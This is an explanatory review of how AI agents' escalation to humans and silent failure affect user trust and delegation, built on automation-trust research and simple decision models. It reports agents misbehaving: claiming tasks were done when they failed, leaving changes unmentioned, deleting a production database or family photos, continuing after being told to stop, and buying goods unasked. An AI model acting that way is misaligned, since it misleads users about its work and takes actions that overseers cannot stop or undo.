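# How AI Agents' Escalation to Humans and Silent Failure Affect User Trust and Delegation

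## What escalation, silent failure, trust and delegation mean

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps on a user's behalf. It may search the web, run code, send messages or pay for things, and it often works unsupervised for long stretches. Eventually it runs into a problem, such as an ambiguous instruction, a missing password or a rejected payment. Escalation means bringing the problem to a person, while silent failure means failing without telling anyone. Researchers want to know how each affects what people think of an agent and how much they let it do alone. They asked the same question about autopilots, alarms and factory controllers decades ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

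### Agents and delegation

Definitions of an agent vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage records by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, add that the system reasons with some autonomy and works towards goals the user has set. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how much the system does between points of human involvement. Whoever sets up the agent largely decides how autonomous it is, since the same model can ask before every step or report only at the end.

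Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to decide how to do it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that users cannot avoid giving agents this discretion, because they instruct them in ordinary language and a request such as "fix this code" leaves most of the steps open. The agent chooses the steps and also how to report them, and silent failure depends on this control over reporting.

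How much this matters depends on the task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list two relevant properties. One is verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to check the result. The other is reversibility, meaning whether the effects can be undone, as they can't be once an email is sent. They also discuss the principal–agent problem from economics, in which whoever does the work has aims of its own and may withhold information from whoever ordered it. They think most present agents arguably have no hidden aims of that kind. Even without such aims, an agent can leave its user just as uninformed.

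### Forms of escalation

Escalation is any act by which an agent brings a matter to a human. In its mildest form, the agent finishes the job and notes a doubt, such as whether the fare it booked includes a suitcase. A question requires more from the user. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and agents working together, gives the example of a support agent whose customer has two open orders and has mentioned cancelling one. The agent sends a question with a fixed set of answers and a default that applies if nobody replies in time. This keeps the work moving, but the default may be wrong.

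An agent that requests approval already has a plan and needs permission to carry it out. An agent can also decline to continue. Under the same protocol, an agent with limited or conflicting evidence states that it is abstaining and gives a category of reason, and the case goes to a suitable person.

In a handoff, the human takes over the task, with or without an account of the work so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends that this account include at least five things: the original goal word for word, what the agent has achieved and what it tried without success, why it stopped, a saved state from which work can resume, and a suggested next step. Without these, the user gets the task back in an unknown condition. A take-over request, an automated car's signal that the driver must resume control, is a handoff under severe time pressure.

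Some definitions of escalation are narrower. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written company policies into automatic checks, counts a customer-service reply as an escalation only if it connects the customer with a human agent, for example by a live transfer or a ticket that a specialist will handle. Asking a clarifying question or giving the customer a phone number to ring does not count. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report very different escalation rates for the same behaviour.

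Most escalations in daily use are probably small. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code, its coding agent, stopped on its own. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for missing credentials or access (12%), and seeking approval (11%).

An agent can under-escalate, acting alone when it should have asked the user, or over-escalate, asking when it should have gone ahead. As an example of under-escalation, Wang and colleagues report that a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. Anthropic warns against both errors in its constitution for Claude, a statement of how the model should behave. Under the constitution, Claude should ask in cases of genuine ambiguity and tell the user when it finds no good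 solution, but should not check in more than necessary on simple tasks.

When an agent should ask a human for help depends on more than its own uncertainty. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that lack a detail which may be in old order records or known only to a manager. Once such an agent has finished all its other work, its best policy uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. If it still has other work, asking sooner can help, because the manager can answer while the agent carries on. But the manager's attention is limited and other agents need it too, so whether to ask also depends on how busy the manager is.

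### Silent failure and false success

A silent failure is one the user receives no notice of, whatever its cause inside the agent. A line in a log that nobody reads does not count as notice. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a user had an agent tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with roughly fifteen years of family photographs had disappeared.

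False success is the subtype of silent failure in which the agent says the task is done when it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines it as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the system. In the paper's example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. Silent failure also includes omissions, as when an agent completes four of five requested changes and never mentions the fifth.

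Advani contrasts false success with honest failure, where the agent admits that it cannot do the task or transfers the customer to a human. The customer has no refund in either case, but after an honest failure she knows this and can call the airline. The two categories are harder to separate in practice. Advani sorted failed runs by looking for phrases typical of each category in the agent's closing message, and about a fifth of the messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. The rate of false success varies widely with the setting.

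Some dramatic failures are not silent. Wang and colleagues distinguish undetected failures from those that people see but have no time to stop, such as a coding agent's deletion of a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. They also distinguish them from failed interventions, in which the user notices the problem and tells the agent to stop, but it continues. Both are bad for the user, but neither misleads her about how the agent is doing.

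### One task, four outcomes

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to move her Thursday flight to Friday morning, for no more than $150, and then goes into a meeting.

| Outcome | What happens | What she sees at the time | What she learns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet success | The agent finds a seat for $90 and the airline confirms it. | A message that she now flies on Friday at 9:10. | She boards on Friday. |
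| Needless escalation | The agent asks whether she wants an aisle seat, although her profile says so. | A question, and a task on hold until she answers. | Perhaps that the cheap seat sold out in the meantime. |
| Useful escalation | The change would cancel her return flight, and the agent asks before paying. | A question that names the problem, and a task on hold. | Usually nothing more, because the loss never happens. |
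| Silent failure | The airline's site rejects the payment, and the agent reports success. | A message that she now flies on Friday at 9:10. | At the airport, that she has no seat and that her Thursday flight left without her. |

The agent's confirmation message reads the same whether or not a seat has been booked. The traveller can judge the agent's questions more easily because she can see what they are about, and she knows that a lost return flight is worth an interruption while an aisle seat is not. But even the benefit of a useful question stays hypothetical, because she never experiences the trip she would have had if the agent had not interrupted her to ask.

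If she checked the airline's website for two minutes on Thursday, she would discover the silent failure while she could still fix it. Whether she checks depends partly on how much she trusts the agent.

### Trust is an attitude, and checking is a behaviour

The standard definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people work with automated systems. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The traveller would not need to trust the agent if she could see every step or had nothing to lose.

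Lee and See define trust as an attitude and place it in a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs feed the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The traveller believes that the agent handled her last three bookings well, feels that it will manage this one, intends to let it use her card, and then may or may not do so. A rival definition, also much cited, treats trust as the intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. *Trust Us*, a short theoretical paper, reconciles the two by proposing that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. On that account, the traveller can trust the agent equally with a $90 ticket and a $9,000 one and still insist on approving the second herself.

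Researchers measure attitudes by asking people, usually with rating scales, but they can observe behaviour directly, as *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues for studies of explainable AI. With agents, the relevant behaviour includes checking the result, interrupting the work, approving or refusing a proposed action, and delegating again later. Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a signal when the system gives one, from reliance, which is leaving the system to work unchecked when it gives none. A traveller complies by answering the agent's question, and relies on the agent by never opening the airline's site to check its work. Many studies of AI advice use "reliance" more loosely to mean accepting what the system recommends.

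How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or who find that the effort outweighs the benefit. People who are confident in their own skill also tend to prefer manual control. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that people may also have to rely on a system they trust little. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students thought more highly of teaching staff than of AI systems but turned to the AI more, largely because they faced fewer social barriers in approaching it.

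There is less numerical evidence that trust and reliance differ. In the experiment reported in *Why not both?* (2023), participants' reliance scores rose 33% in trials where they switched to the model's answer, while their trust scores rose only 5.5%. However, participants reported the reliance scores themselves, so this is weaker evidence than a gap between questionnaire answers and recorded behavior.

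Records of behaviour can also mislead, because behaviour can change while attitudes stay the same. An approval, for example, reveals little about trust on its own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Many of these requests surely concern harmless commands, but the company suspects that people often click by reflex, and it points out that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic was arguing for a product change at the time, so it had reason to think poorly of manual approval.

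Auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission for each action, seems to be a better sign of trust when users choose it than when it is the default. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans started in a mode where an automated check reviews actions in place of the user, so users gave the agent more autonomy without changing any settings.

### Calibrated trust, and the puzzle

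Lee and See advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and leads to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system take it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust is trust below that level, as in the paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Good calibration also has to be specific to the task. A traveller might rightly trust an agent with a simple date change and doubt it on a trip that combines two airlines, and a single trust score would hide that difference.

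Calibrated trust does not require checking everything. Lee and See say it can be right to rely on imperfect automation and accept some wrong outcomes if the burden of monitoring it outweighs the harm from its errors. A ticket that is hard to reverse and takes two minutes to verify is probably worth checking.

To calibrate their trust, though, users need evidence of the agent's limits. An escalation provides it immediately. The traveller learns on Thursday that her agent could not settle the matter alone, and she may think a little less of it. A silent failure does not lower her trust on Thursday and may even raise it, because the booking appears to have gone smoothly. Lee and See described the mechanism in older automation: people build trust mostly from what they observe a system do, and they watch a trusted system less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

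Users may discover an agent's failure late or never, possibly in the worst cases. Mittal and colleagues had 73 experienced users rate written scenarios of agent failure, and the kinds they judged most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions of scenarios, not a test of whether users detect failures, but they suggest that serious failures may not be obvious.

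In the short run, an agent that hides its failures can look more reliable than one that reports them, and a user who goes by appearances may give it more freedom. The long-run effect is harder to work out from definitions. It depends on how far trust falls when the user discovers a hidden failure, and on whether an agent's record of asking at the right moments gives her good reason to believe it when it says the flight is booked.

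## Theories of how signals and failures change trust

Most theories of trust in automation describe a loop. A person starts with an expectation of a system, observes how it performs, revises the expectation, and then decides how much to use the system and how closely to watch it. Escalations and failures change her trust by changing what she observes. If she never learns that a task failed, she revises her expectation as if it had succeeded.

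### The trust feedback loop

In Lee and See's account, trust affects how people use a system, and their use of it limits what they can learn about it. A person who distrusts an agent doesn't use it, so she gathers no evidence that could change her mind. The problem is worst with automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, because operators can observe its work only by using it. They can watch a system that highlights possible targets on a screen even while they ignore its suggestions. AI agents mostly resemble the pump controller, so a traveller who has gone back to booking her own flights won't find out if her agent has improved.

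Small differences in initial trust can therefore grow. Suppose two people trust an agent almost equally, but only one trusts it enough to try it. If it works well, her trust rises and she uses it more, while the other person keeps booking by hand. Lee and See use this process to explain why operators can end up using either fully automatic or fully manual control, and why individuals differ so much.

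Trust also has inertia. A fault has its largest effect immediately, but some of the effect arrives later, and recovery takes time too. Lee and See describe this with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is

dT/dt = k(E − T)

where T is the person's current trust, E is the level that the latest evidence supports, and k is how quickly she adjusts. If her trust closes a quarter of the gap after each task, a gap of 40 points shrinks to 30 and then to 22.5. A time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in a 1994 study that Lee and See cite. A user who adjusts slowly may go on trusting an agent that has recently got worse, or go on doubting one whose maker has fixed it.

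Whether trust recovers depends on the kind of fault. Trust falls after a temporary fault and then recovers, but with a lasting defect, such as a software bug, it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. An escalation can help them understand it. For example, if an agent booking flights explains that one airline's site keeps rejecting its payments, the traveller can book that airline herself and leave the rest to the agent. If the agent hides the failures, she can't find the pattern.

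Gao and Lee (2006) later modeled the loop quantitatively in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They treat reliance as a series of decisions in which the result of each can change the circumstances of the next.

### What people expect before they start

People come to automation with different expectations. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, sorted the findings of 127 studies into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which researchers have linked to age, gender, culture and personality, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the weather on a drive or how confident users feel about doing the job themselves. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. As *Adaptive trust calibration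 for human-AI collaboration* explains, it consists of initial learned trust, formed before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, formed during use.

The psychologist Johannes Kraus combined these layers with Lee and See's loop in a 2020 framework called the Three Stages of Trust. *More Than a Feeling* describes the stages as a person's propensity to trust automation, then initial learned trust, then dynamic learned trust. New experience changes dynamic learned trust, but the person judges that experience against what they already expected.

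When an agent escalates, the same question can therefore disappoint one user and seem normal to another. If the traveller read in an advertisement that her agent can book any flight unaided, a question on her first trip suggests that it falls short. If she read in the instructions that it asks before making any change over $100, she expects the question and has little reason to trust the agent less.

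### Compliance and reliance

Trust in an agent that sometimes asks for help has two parts, which this section has so far treated as one. The user judges whether the agent's questions deserve an answer, and whether she can leave it alone when it asks nothing. The first judgment governs her compliance and the second her reliance, the two responses to alarms that Meyer analysed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

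Whether compliance is justified depends on the chance that there is a problem when the alarm sounds (the positive predictive value). Whether reliance is justified depends on the chance that all is well when the alarm is quiet (the negative predictive value). False alarms lower the positive predictive value, and missed problems lower the negative one. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) sets out the argument that, in theory, false alarms should therefore reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance.

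An agent's needless questions correspond to false alarms, and its silent failures correspond to misses. A traveller whose agent keeps asking about aisle seats would probably start to ignore its questions, but she has no new reason to check its finished bookings. If she finds that it failed to book a flight and didn't tell her, she would probably check its bookings more often but answer its questions as before.

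Real users don't separate the two so neatly, and experiments have found that false alarms can also reduce reliance. One explanation that Wiczorek and colleagues discuss is that people notice false alarms more than misses, especially when the system gives no sign during a miss. The difference is probably larger with agents, because a silent failure can't reduce a user's reliance until she knows about it.

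Agents also differ from a simple alarm in that they usually announce when they have finished. This message signals that the task succeeded, and a false success is such a message sent when the task has failed. A user who catches one has reason to doubt the agent's other completion messages too.

### When an agent should ask

A designer can reduce silent failures by having the agent ask at lower levels of doubt, but the agent will then ask more needless questions. Decision theory offers a way to set the level. Let p be the chance that the agent gets a decision wrong, q the chance that the human would get it wrong, L the cost of an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of interrupting the human. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is pL. If it escalates, the human bears the interruption and may still make a mistake, so the expected cost is c + qL. The agent should therefore escalate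 when

(p − q)L > c

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of error and its user has a 2% chance (q), an error costs $500 (L), and an interruption costs $10 (c). If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is $50. If it asks the user, the expected cost is $20, with $10 for the interruption and $10 for the user's possible mistakes. The agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds q + c/L, which is 4% here, so it should ask in this case.

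The threshold falls as the stakes rise, from 22% when an error costs $50 to 2.2% when it costs $5,000. It never falls below q, however high the stakes, because the user gains nothing from a question that she is as likely as the agent to get wrong.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had worked out a similar rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. LookOut's main uncertainty was whether the user wanted its help with a given message. It could do nothing, ask, or go ahead, and Horvitz compared the expected utility of each option. For going ahead, this is

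P × u(act, wanted) + (1 − P) × u(act, unwanted)

where P is the probability that the user wants the help and u is the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two options have the same form.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that helping a user who wants help is worth 1, leaving her alone when she doesn't want help is also worth 1, and either mistake is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases because it leads to the right result but interrupts her. If P is the probability that she wants help, the program should do nothing when P is below 0.2, ask when P is between 0.2 and 0.8, and help when P is above 0.8. If she is busy and a question is worth only 0.6, the program should ask only when P is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a question is worth less than 0.5, it should never ask.

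Horvitz listed twelve design principles, several of which concern how software should act or ask. It should consider users' attention when deciding when to step in, and make the automated service easy to start or stop. It should ask users about important uncertainties, taking into account how much a needless question would bother them. LookOut withdrew its question if the user didn't answer, but waited longer before doing so when it calculated a higher probability that the user wanted help. Users could also set the thresholds for asking and acting.

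Another of his principles is to do less when unsure, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The escalation rule leaves out middle options like this. The traveller's agent, for example, might be able to hold a seat for 24 hours, which would postpone the question until after her meeting at little risk.

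*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a threshold for current language models. Gu grouped prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, into 30 types of task and measured how often people rated the answers as tied. When the tie rate for a type of task is above a set level, the system takes a precaution, such as asking a clarifying question or having a second model check the work. Gu treats the tie rate as only a rough sign of ambiguity, which is sensible because two models can also tie when both answers are good. The tie rate is a poor substitute for p, and the threshold does not account for how serious an error would be.

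The agent's chance of error, p, is hard to estimate under any version of the rule. An agent that puts it at 3% when it is really 10% will act alone in the example above, without telling its user. The rule also ignores fatigue because it treats each decision separately. After dozens of questions, a user may approve whatever the agent proposes, and her chance of error then approaches the agent's. If q rises to 9%, asking prevents only $5 of expected loss, less than the $10 cost of interrupting her. Each needless question can therefore make later, useful ones less valuable.

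The rule also omits the effect on later trust. A question may make the user think less of the agent, perhaps less than its abilities deserve. It may also give her better information about when to let the agent work unsupervised. One could add a term for this, so that the agent escalates when (p − q)L + V > c, where V is the value of the question's effect on her future decisions. The theory alone doesn't determine whether V is positive or negative.

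### Learning from hidden failures

Hidden failures can make a user overestimate an agent's reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent carries out 100 tasks and fails at 10, but its user notices only 3 of the failures. She starts with a uniform Bayesian prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Her best estimate of the success rate after the tasks is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of tasks plus two. She counts the other 97 tasks as successes, so she estimates 98/102, or about 96%. If she had noticed all 10 failures, she would have estimated 91/102, or about 89%.

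More experience doesn't correct this error. If she keeps noticing only three of every ten failures, her estimate approaches 97% as the number of tasks grows, and she becomes more certain of it, even though the true rate is still 90%.

The error in her estimate is large enough to change what she does. Suppose checking a task costs her $10 and the other figures are the same as in the escalation example. Checking is then worthwhile when the agent's chance of failing exceeds 4%. She estimates that chance at 3.9%, so she doesn't check the agent's work, although its real failure rate is 10%.

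People don't weigh evidence as evenly as this calculation assumes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which 75 people did a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. This habit could happen to correct for hidden failures. If the user in the example counted each failure she noticed as about 3.6 failures, she would arrive at the right estimate of 89%. But the same weighting would make her underrate an agent that reported all 10 of its failures, because she would put its success rate at only 71%.

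Now suppose she discovers one of the seven failures she had missed. Counting that task as a failure lowers her estimate only from 96% to 95%. But she has also learned that a failed task can look like a successful one, so she has to reconsider the other 96 apparent successes. If she concludes that she has been noticing only about three failures in ten, the three she originally noticed imply about ten in all, and her estimate falls to 89%. Most of the fall comes from her doubts about the earlier apparent successes. She therefore has a rational reason to react more strongly to a hidden failure than to one the agent reported at the time, even if both do her the same harm.

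How many of the agent's other reports a user should doubt depends on the cause of the failure. If the fault lies in one airline's payment page, she needs to recheck only her bookings with that airline. If the agent reported success without checking the result, none of its completion messages are good evidence that a task was done.

Escalation changes the example. Suppose that the agent asks for help with 10 of the 100 tasks, 7 of which it would have failed.

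| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Agent carries on alone | 3 | 87 | 90 |

The agent does 90 tasks alone and succeeds at 87 of them, or 96.7%. Previously, tasks it didn't ask about succeeded 90% of the time, so the user now learns more from its silence. If she notices one of the three failures, she will estimate the success rate at 97.8%, which is about one percentage point too high instead of six.

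The benefit depends on the agent asking about the tasks it is likely to fail. If it picked 10 tasks at random, it would catch only one failure on average, and the tasks it did alone would still succeed 90% of the time. After answering ten questions, the user would have no more reason to trust the tasks the agent did without asking.

Improving the agent can also make a larger share of its questions needless. Imagine a later version that would fail at only 10 tasks in 1,000. As before, it asks a question on 70% of the tasks it would fail and on one in 30 of those it would complete successfully, which now gives 7 useful questions and 33 needless ones. When it stays silent it is right 99.7% of the time, so its user has good reason to rely on its silence, but over 80% of its questions are needless. On Meyer's theory her compliance should fall, and she may dismiss one of the seven questions that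 matter. The designers would need to make the agent more selective about when it asks as it improves.

### Which tasks people want to delegate

Trust is only one factor in users' decisions about which tasks to give an agent. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) proposes four factors. Motivation covers how much a person enjoys or values the task and whether they want to master it. Difficulty includes the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task requires, along with confidence in a human's ability to do it. Risk combines the chance of failure, its impact, and the need to hold someone accountable. Trust covers the AI's perceived ability, whether its actions match the person's interests, and whether the person needs an explanation of them.

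Three of these factors overlap with the escalation rule. Trust in the AI's ability is a judgement about p, confidence in human ability is a judgement about q, and impact corresponds to L. Motivation has no counterpart in the rule, although it affects how much of a burden a question is to the user. For example, someone who loves planning trips may welcome questions that another traveller would resent.

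Lubars and Tan tested the factors in a survey of 100 tasks, with about 1,000 responses from paid online workers in the United States. Each person rated one task and chose among four arrangements: no AI, a human in the lead with AI help, an AI in the lead that asks for suggestions or confirmation when appropriate, and full automation. The last two differ partly in whether the AI escalates to a human. People most often chose a human lead with AI help, and the average answer did not favour full automation for any task.

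Trust had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate. The correlation for the AI's perceived ability was 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skill or creativity. Motivation was not significantly correlated with willingness to delegate after correcting for the number of tests, but it seemed to matter in particular cases. For example, people were much less willing to delegate reading their child bedtime stories than scheduling an important business meeting, even though they rated the meeting as riskier.

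None of the components of risk had a significant correlation either, which is surprising given how much the stakes matter in the escalation rule. One possible reason is that higher stakes are a reason to give the task to whichever of the human and the AI is less likely to make a mistake. Participants also responded to imagined choices, with nothing at stake and no record of the AI's performance, and Lubars and Tan acknowledge that the survey may overstate the importance of trust.

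A recent experiment with a working agent also found little effect of risk. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 students carry out tasks such as creating, editing and deleting posts in a web application, most of them with an AI assistant available. The students were not significantly less likely to delegate riskier operations, such as deletions. About half of the variation in how much they used the assistant came from differences between individuals, which fits Hoff and Bashir's view that trust depends partly on the person. But the deletions were set exercises in an application built for the study, so a mistake would have had little consequence for the students.

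## Experiments with alarms and decision aids

According to Meyer's theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Psychologists have tested this with alarms that make only one kind of error. These experiments are the oldest evidence on which kind of error reduces trust in a system more.

### One kind of error at a time

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball near the centre of a box, while also watching a gauge and pressing a key if its value left a safe range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. The safe range changed with each 30-second trial, and the gauge left it in half of the trials.

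One group of students worked without an aid. The other groups had an aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice. The perfect aid was always right. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures in the 80 trials but also gave 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had responded correctly.

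| Aid | Alerts that were correct | Silences that were correct | Response time after a true alert | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| False-alarm-prone | 56% | 100% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Miss-prone | 100% | 56% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The detection score measures how well people told failures from normal readings, and higher is better.

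Misses reduced only reliance, as the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid kept watching the gauge while the voice was quiet and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed, though this made their work with the joystick somewhat worse. When the voice spoke, they responded as fast as students with the perfect aid.

False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took longer to respond to a true alert than unaided students took to notice the failure themselves. They agreed with 93% of the true alerts, so they weren't ignoring the voice. The delay suggests they looked at the gauge before answering, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

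The students' behavior during silences is harder to explain. This aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until they heard a voice alert. But their tracking error before any alert was roughly twice that of students with a perfect aid or no aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and reliance are not entirely independent. They suggest that the many alerts may have been distracting. Alternatively, false alarms may be so noticeable and annoying that people distrust the whole system, including its silences.

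The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and its imperfect aids were poor. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which an aid can leave people worse off than having no aid. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid did detect failures less well than the unaided students, but this result provides little evidence about the effects of a good alarm that is occasionally wrong.

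### Are compliance and reliance independent?

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) found that false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance, a separation that Dixon and colleagues did not find. The 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft, aided by a signalling system that was 90% reliable at some times and 60% at others.

They also measured trust with questionnaires. Loss of trust helped explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but it did not seem to explain why misses reduced reliance. People may check a system more closely when it raises no alarm because they have learned that it misses things, without changing their general opinion of it. A user's trust rating for an AI agent might therefore be a poor guide to whether she checks its finished work.

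The experiments disagree about false alarms and reliance, possibly because false alarms are usually easier to notice than misses. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a drone-monitoring task with a collision-avoidance aid, and made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount whichever error the aid made, but people complied less with the false-alarm-prone aid and relied less on the miss-prone one. Yamani (2025) reported in a talk on the experiment, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, that trust grew over the session only when the aid made no errors.

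An older experiment had suggested the same thing. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that it found misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust when both were easy to spot. So when misses damage trust less than false alarms, it seems to be because people often fail to notice them, not because they forgive them more readily.

*Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022), a meta-analysis, pooled 68 data points from eight publications in which people could not see the raw data behind the aid's judgements. People followed alerts more often (compliance) when a larger share of the alerts were correct, and trusted silences more (reliance) when a larger share of the silences were correct. They seemed to adjust their reliance more than their compliance. Many users of AI agents can't easily see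 how an agent reached its result either. Although the meta-analysis covers few publications, it suggests that these users can still learn how much to trust an agent's silence if they find out how its tasks ended.

The average may also hide large differences between people. In a related experiment, 41 people used an imperfect aid to detect threats while doing a tracking task. Many settled on an extreme strategy as the session went on, either following the aid or disregarding it. Lee and See's feedback loop predicts this kind of split.

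### Seeing errors and explaining them

How far trust falls after an error depends partly on what people expected. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave its judgement. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids.

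*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a likely cause, called the perfect automation schema. People expect a machine to be flawless, so its errors stand out and they underestimate how often it is right. This bias could affect an agent that reports every failure more than one that hides most of them.

When Dzindolet and colleagues told the students why the aid might make mistakes, the students trusted it more and relied on it more. They did so even when the aid wasn't reliable enough to justify it, because the explanation helped them understand its errors but didn't make those errors less frequent.

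An agent's explanation of a failure is most useful if it helps the user predict the next one, for example by naming the airline whose site rejects the agent's payments. A message that "websites sometimes time out" doesn't help her decide what to do differently, yet it may reassure her almost as much. Designers who measure only whether trust recovers after an explained failure could not distinguish useful explanations from merely reassuring ones.

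### Complacency and the first failure

In the false-alarm experiments, errors were frequent and people expected them. A user whose agent nearly always works may instead become complacent, checking it too little because it seems to be working.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants and switched between the low and high levels every ten minutes for others.

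After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed. This included people whose routine was constantly poor, so consistency seems to have dulled their attention even when performance was low. When monitoring the system was their only task, though, people caught malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. Complacency appeared only when other work competed for their attention, as it normally does for people using an agent, since they usually delegate a task in order to do something else.

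In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking. It causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

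A false success can cause both kinds of error. The traveller who reads that her flight is booked doesn't check the airline's site, which is an error of omission. If she then cancels her hotel room for Thursday night because of the message, she makes an error of commission.

The first failure after a long run of successes is especially easy to miss, because nothing has given the person a reason to look. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. Some of the inattention behind it is sensible. The user from the previous section, for example, starts with a uniform prior and finds checking worthwhile only if the chance of failure exceeds 4%. After 24 bookings that all seem to have succeeded, her best estimate of that chance is 1 in 26, or 3.8%, so she should stop checking. If the next booking fails silently, she will count it as her 25th success.

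The 1993 experiment offers only weak support for the idea that an agent's occasional questions would keep its user alert. The changing routine kept the pilots alert, but it missed more malfunctions at some times than at others, so they had more reason to watch it when it was doing badly. An agent's question about an aisle seat doesn't give the traveller a similar reason to check whether her payment went through.

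### The cry wolf effect in the laboratory and at work

The cry wolf effect occurs when people experience so many false alarms that they ignore true ones or answer them late. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, describe it as well researched and cite several experiments that found it. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* lists some simulator studies in which more false collision warnings made drivers comply less, but others in which compliance stayed about the same.

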